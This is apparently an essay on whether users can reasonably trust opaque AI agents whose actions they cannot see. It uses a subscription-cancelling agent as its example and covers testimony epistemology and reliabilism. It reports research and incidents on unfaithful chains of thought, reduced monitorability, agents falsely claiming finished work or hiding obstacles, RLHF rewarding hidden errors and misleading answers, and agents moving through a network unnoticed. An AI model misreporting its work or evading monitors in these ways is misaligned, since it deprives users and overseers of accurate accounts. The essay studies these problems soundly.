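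Software logs are meant for engineers, so an accurate entry can mean nothing to a customer. Yocco's example is "Executing function 402". Specialists can also misjudge what they read. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, weeks before the breach, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and judged that the test did not need to stop.

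People who write a log by hand may leave out the most important entry. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft and met the same fault. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew's note for the mechanics mentioned disagreeing speed and altitude readings, but not that they had switched off the motor. The next crew therefore did not learn what had saved the flight. An automatic log would be less likely to omit such a step, but the step might be hard to find among thousands of others.

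The timing of disclosure matters because some actions cannot be undone. If the agent cancels a film subscription by mistake, the user can sign up again, but she cannot unsend a false statement to a company's complaints desk. Yocco suggests that the agent can take important but reversible actions without asking, then notify the user and offer an "undo" button. Before important actions that cannot be reversed, it should explain what it is about to do and wait for permission. He reserves these requests for irreversible actions because users who get too many alerts stop paying attention to them. A request for permission informs the user only if the agent describes its plan accurately.

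The length of a log is a problem even for a small task. Suppose the subscription agent logs 50 events for each of the eleven subscriptions, about as many as Meridian's system records for a claim. If the user spends ten seconds on each entry, she will need about an hour and a half to read the log of a job that took the agent 20 minutes. She could probably cancel the four subscriptions herself in that time.

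At OpenAI, these records amount to 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. Elbalad News' Arabic-language report *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* includes the company's own illustration that, if all of it were English text, one person reading 240 words a minute without a break would need about 66 million years to read it. The figure follows if each word and the space after it take up six bytes.

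$$\frac{50\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}}{240\times 6\ \text{bytes per minute}}\approx 3.5\times10^{13}\ \text{minutes}\approx 66\ \text{million years}$$

The review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*. It is also slow. OpenAI discovered only on 29 September, almost three weeks after its email about Medicare, that in June its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. The *Guardian* attributed the delay to the volume of data. No team of people could read it all, so OpenAI's staff now depend partly on other AI tools to search the records and find out what the agents did.

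## What is lost when workings and actions are both hidden

People can use records and results to judge a system whose workings they do not understand. Kaminski counts this among the merits of judging AI by its reliability. One can compare two systems directly by the share of attempts each gets right, and the opacity of the models usually does not matter.

A hypothetical case in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* shows how a visible result can make up for hidden workings. Security services use an opaque system to spot possible threats, and it flags somebody who is unarmed. They could not have predicted this mistake because they do not know which patterns the system learned from its training data. But a person decides what happens next, and she can see from video footage that there is no weapon. If the same software controls a weapon that selects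 and attacks targets by itself, the mistake is just as unpredictable, and there may be nobody able to stop the attack.

Knowing how a system works can also make up for not seeing what it does. In the 1970s, the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. They reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and wrote a computer program to check them. The calculation was too long for anyone to follow, but they knew how the program dealt with each case, because they had designed it to do what they would have done by hand.

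Each kind of access also provides information that the other lacks. A gardener who understands how her watering timer works can't tell from that alone that its battery is flat, so she has to look at the soil. In the pneumonia project, the predictions for past patients looked good, and only a readable rule revealed that the system would send the next patient with asthma home.

### The argument

A user who faces double opacity has neither kind of access to fall back on. One can set out the consequences for trust as an argument:

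1. Trust is reasonable only if the person who trusts has some ground for it.
2. A user's first-hand grounds for trusting a system are her knowledge of how it works and her knowledge of what it has done.
3. Model opacity takes away her knowledge of how it works.
4. Action opacity takes away her knowledge of what it has done.
5. Therefore, any ground she still has must come from the system's own word, from other people, or from the provider's situation.

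"First-hand" grounds here are facts about the system that the user knows without taking anyone's word for them. The provider's situation includes what the company would lose if the agent failed or deceived the user. In the subscription case, the remaining grounds might be the agent's one-paragraph summary, a friend's recommendation, and the thought that a well-known company would want to avoid a scandal over false refund claims. The argument does not show whether any of these is good enough.

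Kaminski's chapter in the volume by Bücker and colleagues holds, as Simmel does, that nobody needs to trust what they can see for themselves. Action opacity can therefore make room for trust with one errand, but it can also remove a ground for trust with another. If the user watches the agent cancel her gym membership, she does not have to trust it with that cancellation, but what she saw gives her some reason to trust it with the next one. If she can see none of the errands, she has no earlier cases to judge it by.

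### Believing by default

The premise that reasonable trust needs a ground is not obviously true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger for directions and is told that her hotel is three blocks down the road. She knows next to nothing about him, yet she seems justified in believing him.

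Philosophers have disagreed about such cases since the eighteenth century. David Hume held that people are right to believe reports only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid objected that people would then become more trusting with experience, whereas small children are the most trusting of all. He concluded that nature intends people to believe others before they can judge for themselves. His modern followers hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it. Fricker's *Against Gullibility* describes this as a right to assume without evidence that a speaker is trustworthy, barring special circumstances. If users have this right towards AI agents, the woman with the subscriptions needs no grounds for believing the summary.

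One argument for the right is that the alternative demands too much. To find out whether Alice usually tells the truth, someone might ask Bill, but would then need Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable, and so on. People also don't have time to check for themselves what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, C. A. J. Coady raised both difficulties against the view that people must first establish that testimony in general is reliable. These difficulties are less of a problem for someone who wants only a reason to believe this speaker on this occasion, and a user could reasonably ask an agent for that.

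Coady also has an argument from interpretation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* illustrates with Martians. People on Earth who hear Martians talking can work out what their words mean only by assuming that what the Martians say generally fits what is going on around them. Coady infers that any testimony people can interpret must be generally reliable. Peter Graham's counterexample is a community of honest people who understand each other perfectly but have such poor memories, or such poor perception of distant things, that most of their beliefs about the world beyond their immediate surroundings are false. Similarly, an agent's summary could be written in flawless English and still be wrong because the agent misread every cancellation page.

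Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that only a source with rational abilities can produce intelligible statements, and that reason tends towards truth. He concluded that a person may accept a statement that she understands and that somebody presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. One objection in the Internet Encyclopedia is that a rational source may still be malfunctioning, so the hearer needs some reason to assume that it is not.

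This argument may not apply to AI agents, because Burge wrote about rational speakers and people disagree about whether a language model is one. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of an alien's notebook that falls to the ground, with text that looks like English and describes tigers eating the aliens' friends. Lackey thinks it would be irresponsible to believe the story without some positive reason, such as evidence that the aliens really write in English and are not being ironic. The agent's user is better off than the finder of the notebook, because developers train language models on human writing, so the words very probably mean what they appear to mean. That is a reason to think she understands the agent's summary correctly, but hardly a reason to think it is true.

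Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains that Burge's entitlement holds only if believing what one hears reliably produces true beliefs in normal conditions. Normal conditions are roughly those in which humans evolved language and each person learns to speak, that is, conversations with other people. The entitlement continues outside these conditions as long as the hearer has no reason to think that she has left them. Someone who mistakes an agent's email for a human clerk's might therefore still be entitled to believe it. The woman with the subscriptions knows that software wrote her summary, and if she has read about the model that made up earnings figures for a California county, she has some reason for doubt. The strength of that reason depends on how similar that model and task are to hers, which she may not know.

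Some defenders of the default add that a hearer must be alert enough to notice any signs that a statement is false. Action opacity makes this condition hard to assess. If the agent falsely reports that it closed an account, the evidence is on another company's server, where even a very alert user would not see it. If she still meets the condition because she would notice any sign that reached her, the condition offers little protection against gullibility, since a system could satisfy it by hiding the signs from her.

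Another argument for taking AI systems at their word appeals to what people already do. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people routinely treat AI outputs as testimony and adjust their trust to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the system's track record. It argues that they therefore need a principled reason to dismiss everything a system says about its inner states. It calls for an unprejudiced evaluation, which may still end in disbelief. An agent's reports about errands seem to deserve the same treatment. But the evaluation requires evidence, and the user of the subscription agent has no track record she can consult first-hand.

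Even if the right to believe by default does extend to AI agents, the summary would then give the user her reason for trust. This changes the argument less than one might expect, because the conclusion already lists the system's own word as a possible source. The default view does refute the idea that she must be able to state her ground. Burge uses "entitlement" where a hearer is in fact right to believe something, and reserves "justification" for cases where she is aware of it. The premise is more plausible if "ground" covers both.

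People can also have good reasons to use a system they have no grounds to trust. *Practical Judgment* argues that the default should be not to deploy opaque systems, but that a military commander should consider one if she would otherwise be too overloaded to judge well and has no better alternative. Her own limits give her a reason to use the system, but they are not evidence that it will hit the right target. Similarly, someone too ill to go through her bank statements might sensibly let an agent try, even if she expects it to make mistakes.

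### Familiarity and visible design

The premise about first-hand grounds allows only knowledge of how the system works and knowledge of what it has done. Familiarity might seem to be a third ground. An experienced dog handler can tell from small cues what her dog is doing and about to do, without any theory of its brain. *Practical Judgment* argues that operators can get to know an opaque AI system in a similar way and learn to recognise when it is nearing the limits of its abilities. The paper offers no test of this, but the idea matches many people's experience with machines.

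This kind of familiarity comes from watching, so it is a form of knowledge about what the system has done. The handler sees the dog lose a scent, and next time she recognises the hesitation that came before. The user of the subscription agent sees only one paragraph per errand. After fifty errands, she will know the agent's tone very well and could probably spot an unusually short summary, but she will not know which summaries were false unless she found out some other way. She may even wrongly learn to trust confident summaries, because when weeks pass without trouble the errand seems to have gone well, even if the agent invented a hospital stay to get the refund.

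Visible design is a more promising candidate. In his 2026 chapter, Kaminski argues that people can sometimes tell from a thing which values guided its makers, without having met them. Someone looking at a chair can find clues to whether its designer cared most about strength, comfort or price. An analyst who finds that a system is unusually hard to hack can say that its developers took security seriously. Kaminski compares this to an electoral map whose boundaries give one group's votes disproportionate weight. People can see that the map is unfair without knowing who drew it, although they might need that knowledge to tell malice from incompetence.

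Kaminski concedes that this works much less well for AI models, where people depend far more on the expertise of others. A user can at least inspect the parts of the design she interacts with. If the agent asks for permission before it sends a message in her name, and lets her restrict it to reading her mailbox, she has some evidence that the provider thought about what could go wrong. This is mainly evidence about the company, so it counts towards the provider's situation. She still has to assume that the agent keeps to the restriction when she is not looking. A permission screen also takes much less work to build than a reliable agent, so a careless provider could have one too.

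### Partial opacity and late discoveries

Opacity comes in degrees, so the premises about model opacity and action opacity are too strong if they mean that the user knows nothing. She knows that the agent searched her mailbox, so she can guess that it might misjudge a service that never sends emails. She may also know that language models sometimes invent facts. This limited knowledge of how the system works helps her decide where to look first.

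Some errors also come to light later, such as a monthly charge that should have stopped but continues. These discoveries give the user first-hand grounds for judging the agent, but often only after she has acted on her trust. By the time she notices a mistake at a yearly renewal, she may have given the agent dozens of other errands.

The errors she discovers are not typical of all the agent's errors, since she may never notice a false refund claim or an overlooked subscription. More accurate premises would be that double opacity removes most of her first-hand evidence and distorts the rest. This distortion can make the worse of two systems look better, as a simple calculation shows.

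### How a worse system can look better

Let p be the failure rate, the share of tasks that a system gets wrong, and d the detection rate, the share of those failures that the user notices. Over N tasks, she can expect to notice

$$N\times p\times d$$

failures. Suppose that she gives 200 tasks to each of two agents, A and B. The numbers are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (p) | 5% | 20% |
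| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 10% |
| Failures in 200 tasks | 10 | 40 |
| Failures the user notices | 8 | 4 |
| Failures she does not notice | 2 | 36 |
| Share of apparently successful tasks that failed | 2 of 192, about 1% | 36 of 196, about 18% |

System B fails four times as often as system A but appears to fail half as often. A user who went by her own experience would choose B. The last row gives what she probably most wants to know, the chance that something is wrong with a job that looks fine. That chance is about one in a hundred with A and almost one in five with B.

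B looks better because she is eight times as likely to notice a failure by A as one by B, even though B fails four times as often. This can happen even if she is careful. A's typical mistake might be to leave a monthly charge running, which she would see on her next bank statement, while B's might be harder to notice, such as overlooking unused subscriptions or making false statements to companies. Training that rewards a model for looking right could also lower the detection rate.

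If the user knew d, she could work backwards. Writing q for the share of all tasks in which she notices a failure, the true failure rate is

$$p=\frac{q}{d}$$

With system B, q is 4 out of 200, or 2%. If she notices every failure, the true rate is also 2%; if she notices one in ten, it is 20%; and if she notices one in fifty, the agent has failed at every task. Four observed failures are compatible with all of these rates, so without knowing d she can conclude only that the agent fails at least 2% of the time. To estimate d, she would have to check some of the tasks thoroughly, including ones that looked fine, and a small sample would leave a wide margin of error.

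The same ambiguity affects a single system over time. If she notices eight failures in 200 tasks before an update and four in the next 200, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or she may be noticing half as large a share of them. Someone who rarely finds a mistake also has an understandable reason to check less, and if she does, d falls and the agent looks even better.

The example assumes that both agents get equally difficult tasks, that each has a constant failure rate, and that the user is equally likely to notice each of an agent's failures. The counts are averages, and real ones would vary by chance. The example also treats all failures as equally bad, although one false claim in her name could matter more than ten missed subscriptions. It assumes, too, that she never mistakes a correct result for a failure. If she did so with 2% of the correct results, she would count about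 12 failures for A and 7 for B, so B would still look better. Other numbers could reverse the ranking. For instance, if she noticed 40% of B's failures instead of 10%, she would count 16 and choose A. The example therefore shows that her experience can mislead her badly, but not how often it does.

Model opacity makes this harder to correct. If the user could read system B's rules, she might find that it treats a subscription as unused whenever her mailbox contains no recent message from the company. She would see that this is a poor test for a gym, and she could check the affected subscriptions without waiting until she noticed a failure. For a system as simple as the watering timer, she could even list the main ways it might fail and work out which she would notice. She can't make such a list for an opaque agent. She knows only about the failures that happened to reach her, and she can't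 tell from the agent's workings or its visible actions what share of the total they are.

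## What the system says about itself

If the user can learn little from the subscription agent's workings or visible actions, she may have to rely on its self-report, meaning what it says about its reasons or actions. "I cancelled the gym because you had stopped going" is a report of reasons, and it is true only if her absence from the gym led the model to cancel. "I cancelled the gym and checked the confirmation page" is a report of actions, and the gym's records or the agent's log could show it to be false. There is no comparable record of a model's reasons, so researchers test reports of reasons by experiment.

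### Testing a stated reason

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually influenced the model's answer. Researchers usually cannot find those factors inside the model, so they add one themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that favours a wrong option. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and another claims to come from a stolen answer key.
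3. If the model switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another AI model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Young took the six kinds of hint from a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. In that experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint only 25% of the time when the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young found higher rates, with an average of 69.7% across 10,276 influenced answers and a range of 39.7% to 89.9% among individual models. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

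These results don't show that models became much more honest within a year. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both experiments and scored 74.8% in Young's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the provider may have updated the model. Scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Young used keyword matching and a panel of three other models instead, the average for the same answers rose to 82.6%, and the model that had ranked seventh came first.

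Acknowledgment also depended on the kind of hint. When a hint had changed their answer, models acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases if it was the stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% if it was a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. An agent that keeps a newspaper subscription because it kept it last year is similarly influenced by an earlier choice. If the pattern carries over to such errands, the agent's explanation would be especially likely to leave out that reason.

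Most of these acknowledgements would never reach a user. Young searched for words that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it might also arise because final answers are short and leave most things out, and keyword matching is a rough method. The effect on the user is the same either way, because she usually reads only the final answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed providers' controls in May, OpenAI supplied summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default.

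*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, so these artificial hints are not the only cause of the problem. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions but argues for it differently each time. Suppose someone asks whether one river is longer than another, then swaps the rivers, and the model says yes both times. Each argument may sound plausible, but it is unlikely that both produced the answers.

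### Reading the reasoning for warning signs

A chain of thought can be incomplete and still useful. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, distinguish reasoning that matches a model's internal computation from reasoning that merely tends to reveal unsafe behaviour. The second property is part of what researchers call *monitorability*. If the subscription agent's reasoning contains a plan to tell a company that the user never authorised a payment, a monitor can flag the plan, even if the same text gives a false reason for picking that company.

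OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

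The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed in unrelated text, and other tests suggested that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. A user could therefore have an agent that misbehaves less often but have less chance of finding out when it does. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

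A model may also do part of its reasoning without writing it down. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models on more than 30,000 questions without a chain of thought. They measured performance by how long a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. This was just over 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and the figure for the leading models has doubled roughly every year. Gould and Ward's median forecast is more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, with considerable uncertainty.

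Deciding whether a gym membership looks unused might take a person less than three minutes. If a model can make that decision without written reasoning, any reasoning it does write would be a poor guide to how it decided. New designs could make written reasoning even less reliable as a guide. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass calculations through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

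### Claims of finished work

An agent's reports of its actions are easier to test because researchers can compare them with what it changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines "false success" as a mismatch between an agent's claim to have completed a task and the actual state of the software. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps, a database records the true outcome whatever the agent writes. Among agents designed to announce when they had finished, false success made up 75.8% of failures. Some had looked up the relevant information, changed nothing, and declared the task complete.

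This figure means that when one of these agents failed, it usually reported success, not that three quarters of all claims of success are false. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, because agents claimed completion after very little exploration. The confident closing messages also misled judges deciding whether the agents had succeeded.

Another method is to make a task impossible and see whether the agent admits it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) asked agents to work on a file after disabling every tool that could read it, or to download a document that did not exist. An honest agent would report the obstacle and would not go on to steps that depend on a file it has never read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of this kind by Guo and colleagues, in which agents concealed the obstacles and reported success.

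Similar things happen outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported, and 679 of the reports, or 10.3%, concerned agents that misrepresented what they had done. One user found that one of 15 files was unchanged, although the agent had said it was updated. Another 3.2% of the reports concerned false accounts of the files or systems the agent was working in, and 3.1% concerned false accounts of its tools, such as whether it could send an email. These percentages don't measure how often agents misreport their work, because they are shares of known failures and users had to notice a false report before they could complain about it.

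AI companies now look for the problem themselves. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming*, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that when Claude Opus 5 delegates parts of a task to helper agents, called subagents, it can pass on their claims without verifying them. If the subscription agent had a subagent cancel the gym membership, "I cancelled it" might be a claim the agent never checked.

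A system can make a false report without lying. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied agents that move around a simulated environment and have to report when they have finished. Some reported success without having made any progress, and the experiment could not determine whether they had misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task. One model also made the opposite error. In 201 of the 399 runs in which it had reached its goal, it never reported success, and mostly kept moving around. A missing report can therefore mean either that the system has not reached its goal or that it has reached it without reporting success.

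### How training can reward looking successful

A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, may be one cause of false reports. People compare a model's outputs, developers use the comparisons to build a scoring rule, and training adjusts the model to get higher scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of what the model did.

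Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose that a working installation is worth 1 to the rater and a failed one 0 (the numbers here are invented). Two attempts fail in the same way, but only the first leaves an error message in the log. The rater knows that the first attempt is worth 0. With the second, the log looks clean, so she thinks there is a 60% chance that it worked, and its expected value to her is 0.6. In the usual model of such choices, the probability that she prefers the second attempt is

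$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(0.6-0)}}$$

where β measures how consistently she chooses the option she thinks is better. If β is 5, she prefers the attempt with the hidden error about 95% of the time. Training on many such comparisons teaches the scoring rule that clean logs are good and pushes the model towards producing them. Fixing the installation would achieve this, but so would hiding the error, which may be easier. Nobody has to want a deceptive assistant, and the assistant does not need a plan to deceive anyone.

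Lang and colleagues call the rater's mistake an overestimation error:

$$E^{+}=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G)$$

Here G is the attempt's true worth and G_obs is its apparent worth, so the hidden failure has an error of 0.6. "Deceptive inflation" means behaviour that increases this error on average. "Overjustification" means giving up some true worth to make a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail. The paper proves that if what happened fully determines what raters see, then a model that is optimal by the learned score but not truly optimal must show at least one of the two.

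The proof relies on a simplified picture of raters. An ideal rater who knew exactly how the model behaves would not be fooled, though Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic. They also leave out systems that report their own results to people, such as an AI that manages someone's assets and assures them that the value is rising. The subscription agent is such a system. Its user may also be one of the raters, since people could give ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages behind them, and OpenAI's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on that feedback. A user who approves a summary because it sounds competent rewards the system for sounding competent.

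Time pressure can have a similar effect when raters see the whole output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models in the ordinary way, without instructing them to mislead. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the scoring rule, but barely made the outputs more correct.

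Training made the models' wrong outputs more convincing. In one of the question-answering experiments, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models invented evidence or quoted it selectively, and wrote programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try but failed on harder cases. These experiments were done in 2024 on models far weaker than today's, so the rates may not apply to current agents. But the same pressure to be convincing exists wherever approval is easier to get than success.

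Lang and colleagues proposed a training method that accounts for the rater's limited view. It improved results in small experiments but cannot always recover what people want. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a later, more direct approach, in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had broken the rules. In five tests for hallucination, or invented information, the model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%. It neither hallucinated nor confessed in 42.2% of cases, and in 11% it confessed to a hallucination that had not occurred. It could not confess to behaviour that it did not recognise as wrong, which might include misreading a cancellation page.

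### Can a report count without a speaker behind it?

Even an accurate self-report may not carry the responsibilities that a person takes on by making a claim. In the volume by Bücker and colleagues, Sebastian Bücker and Nico Formánek argue that language models cannot take part in what the philosopher Robert Brandom calls giving and asking for reasons. In Brandom's account, someone who makes a claim has to give up claims that conflict with it, accept what follows from it, and be ready to give reasons for it.

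A man in his sixties had double vision after a heart procedure. His physician told him it was a harmless after-effect. ChatGPT gave him the same answer with a better explanation, so he did nothing more. He later went to an emergency department, where doctors suspected an acute stroke and eventually diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. When the doctors who reported the case asked ChatGPT whether such symptoms could indicate a stroke, its answer was yes. The two answers are inconsistent, because anyone who accepts the second should send the man to hospital. The hospital doctors, by contrast, revised their first diagnosis when test results justified it.

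Bücker and Formánek argue that a language model cannot make such a revision. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and during a conversation only the input changes. An apology or a corrected answer, which may look like a change of mind, comes from the same function as the original answer. If a user asks the subscription agent whether it is sure that it cancelled the gym membership, she gets another output from the process she was worried about.

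The argument covers only the standard design without external memory, and Bücker and Formánek are unsure whether newer reasoning models fit it. Agents often keep notes and records of earlier steps, so many fall outside its scope. One could also object that a conversation is a kind of memory, since a correction in it affects every later answer. That would give the model a changing state, but it would not settle whether the model is answerable for what it says. The physician in the example made the same mistake as ChatGPT, but the patient could have gone back and demanded an explanation.

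A commentary from Warwick Business School is more optimistic, arguing that we could question AI systems the way we question people. People cannot inspect each other's brains, or even their own, but they get along by asking for reasons, testing the answers and asking what would have happened in other circumstances. The hint experiments do something like this, and they work because the researchers know what they changed and can see the result. The user of the subscription agent can ask what it would have done if she had gone to the gym in March, but she cannot easily check the answer.

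Perhaps she does not need a partner in reasoning. A thermometer has no responsibilities, but its reading is good evidence if she knows how often and how far it is wrong, and self-reports can be used in the same way. In the confession tests, about 44% of the answers in the four groups contained a hallucination, compared with about 6% of those without a confession. The absence of a confession was therefore evidence against a hallucination, whether or not the model intended it as such.

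For reports of action, let p be the agent's failure rate, as before, and f the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports every real success, the probability that a task it calls finished really is finished is

$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p\,f}$$

A report such as "I cancelled it and checked" is stronger evidence of success if the agent rarely claims success after failing. Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks. Without any report, the user should be 80% confident that a given task succeeded. If the agent claims success on 75.8% of its failed tasks, as in the AppWorld tests, its claim raises that confidence only to 84%. If it does so on 5% of them, its claim raises that confidence to almost 99%.

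As with the detection rate, the user cannot work out f from her own experience. Someone who can see the outcomes, such as an outside auditor, would have to measure it. The measurement would need to cover the version of the agent she uses and errands like hers, since false success varies with the difficulty of the task.

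## Is a good record enough?

If somebody measured how often the subscription agent succeeds, its user might not need to understand the model or believe its summaries. She could rely on its track record, the share of past cases in which it did what it should. Most people trust lifts and painkillers this way.

Kaminski traces the idea to Hume, who thought that people could judge from their own experience how far to believe someone. In his view, they divide the number of true statements she has made by the total. Developers calculate the same ratio for an image classifier, dividing its correct classifications by all of its classifications. They also want the ratio to hold up on new and messier data, because a model can score well merely by fitting the data it was tested on.

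The method can also be applied to someone with no history. A bank that knows nothing about a new customer's repayment history can put her in a group whose record it does know, based on her education, her address or whether she keeps a car in a garage. Kaminski, in a chapter of the volume by Bücker and colleagues, observes that such a bank relies on its statistical procedure, and only through it on the customer. Likewise, a user who judges a new agent by the record of similar agents relies on the agent only through that comparison.

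### Reliability without understanding

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) turns this everyday practice into a theory called computational reliabilism. The theory adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A scientist's belief in the result of a computer simulation is therefore justified if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody could follow all its steps. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup tomorrow more likely than a lucky cup from a bad machine does.

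In Goldman's theory, the believer need not know that the process is reliable. Suppose that two people receive the same summary, one from a reliable agent and the other from an unreliable one. Only the first is justified in believing it, although neither can tell which agent she has. This may be correct as an account of justification, but it doesn't help anyone choose an agent. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for a computer system cannot just assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

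Durán and Formanek therefore add that researchers must be able to justify the methods by which they judge a simulation reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start by placing households at random. If the random number generator is faulty, the researchers cannot trust the result, however careful they were about everything else. Each method needs support from another reliable method, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

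They name four sources of evidence for reliability, which one can try to apply to the subscription agent.

| Source | For a simulation | For the subscription agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements | There are no equations for "unused", but someone could compare the agent's claims with the companies' records |
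| Robustness analysis | Build several different models and see whether they agree | Give several agents the same bank statements, although agents trained on similar text may share a mistake |
| History of successes and failures | Look at how earlier uses turned out | Look at earlier errands whose true outcome somebody found out |
| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists | Ask someone who has worked on such agents |

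Durán and Formanek give most weight to verification and validation, and consider expert knowledge rather weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. But for the agent, both validation and history depend on somebody knowing what happened at the gym. Computational reliabilism addresses model opacity by looking at results instead of workings. If the results are hidden from the user too, the theory still describes what would justify her belief, but she cannot find out whether she has that justification.

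### Accurate at what?

A system can also score well on a test that measures the wrong thing. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies computational reliabilism to machine learning and groups the evidence for reliability into three types: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes by which a research community comes to accept it. He holds that reliability is a tendency to give true results across a suitable range of cases, including those that have not come up yet, and is "not merely a matter of track record".

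His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used over 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's AUC, the measure used in the pneumonia study, was 0.954, close to a perfect 1. To test whether it had memorised the photos, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as tossing a coin.

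Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for judging anyone to be a criminal from their face. The test with random labels suggests that the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos, but not that the difference was criminality. The original labels recorded only whom the courts had convicted and whom the police were looking for.

If an agent correctly identifies 95% of unused subscriptions in a test, that result depends on how the testers decided which ones were unused. If they counted every subscription without a recent email as unused, an agent could get an excellent score by following the same poor rule, and would then cancel gym memberships that people use every week but get no emails about.

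### Does someone have to answer for it?

Even a well-chosen score leaves out responsibility. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from a common view of how scientists depend on one another. Research teams divide their work so finely that nobody can check all of it, so members have to trust each other to be honest and careful. The philosopher John Hardwig called the trustworthiness of such colleagues "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". This is trust in Baier's sense, which a colleague can betray by inventing data or stealing an idea. Peer review and training reduce the need for this trust, but reviewers have to be trustworthy too.

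Instruments used to fit this picture easily. A biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it, as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen's argument is that opaque AI breaks the connection:

1. A scientist may depend on work that she cannot check only if she can trust someone who is accountable for it.
2. An instrument cannot be accountable, so she has to trust a person who understands it and takes responsibility for it.
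3. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, including its developers.
4. Therefore, a scientist who uses such a system depends on it without anyone she can properly trust.

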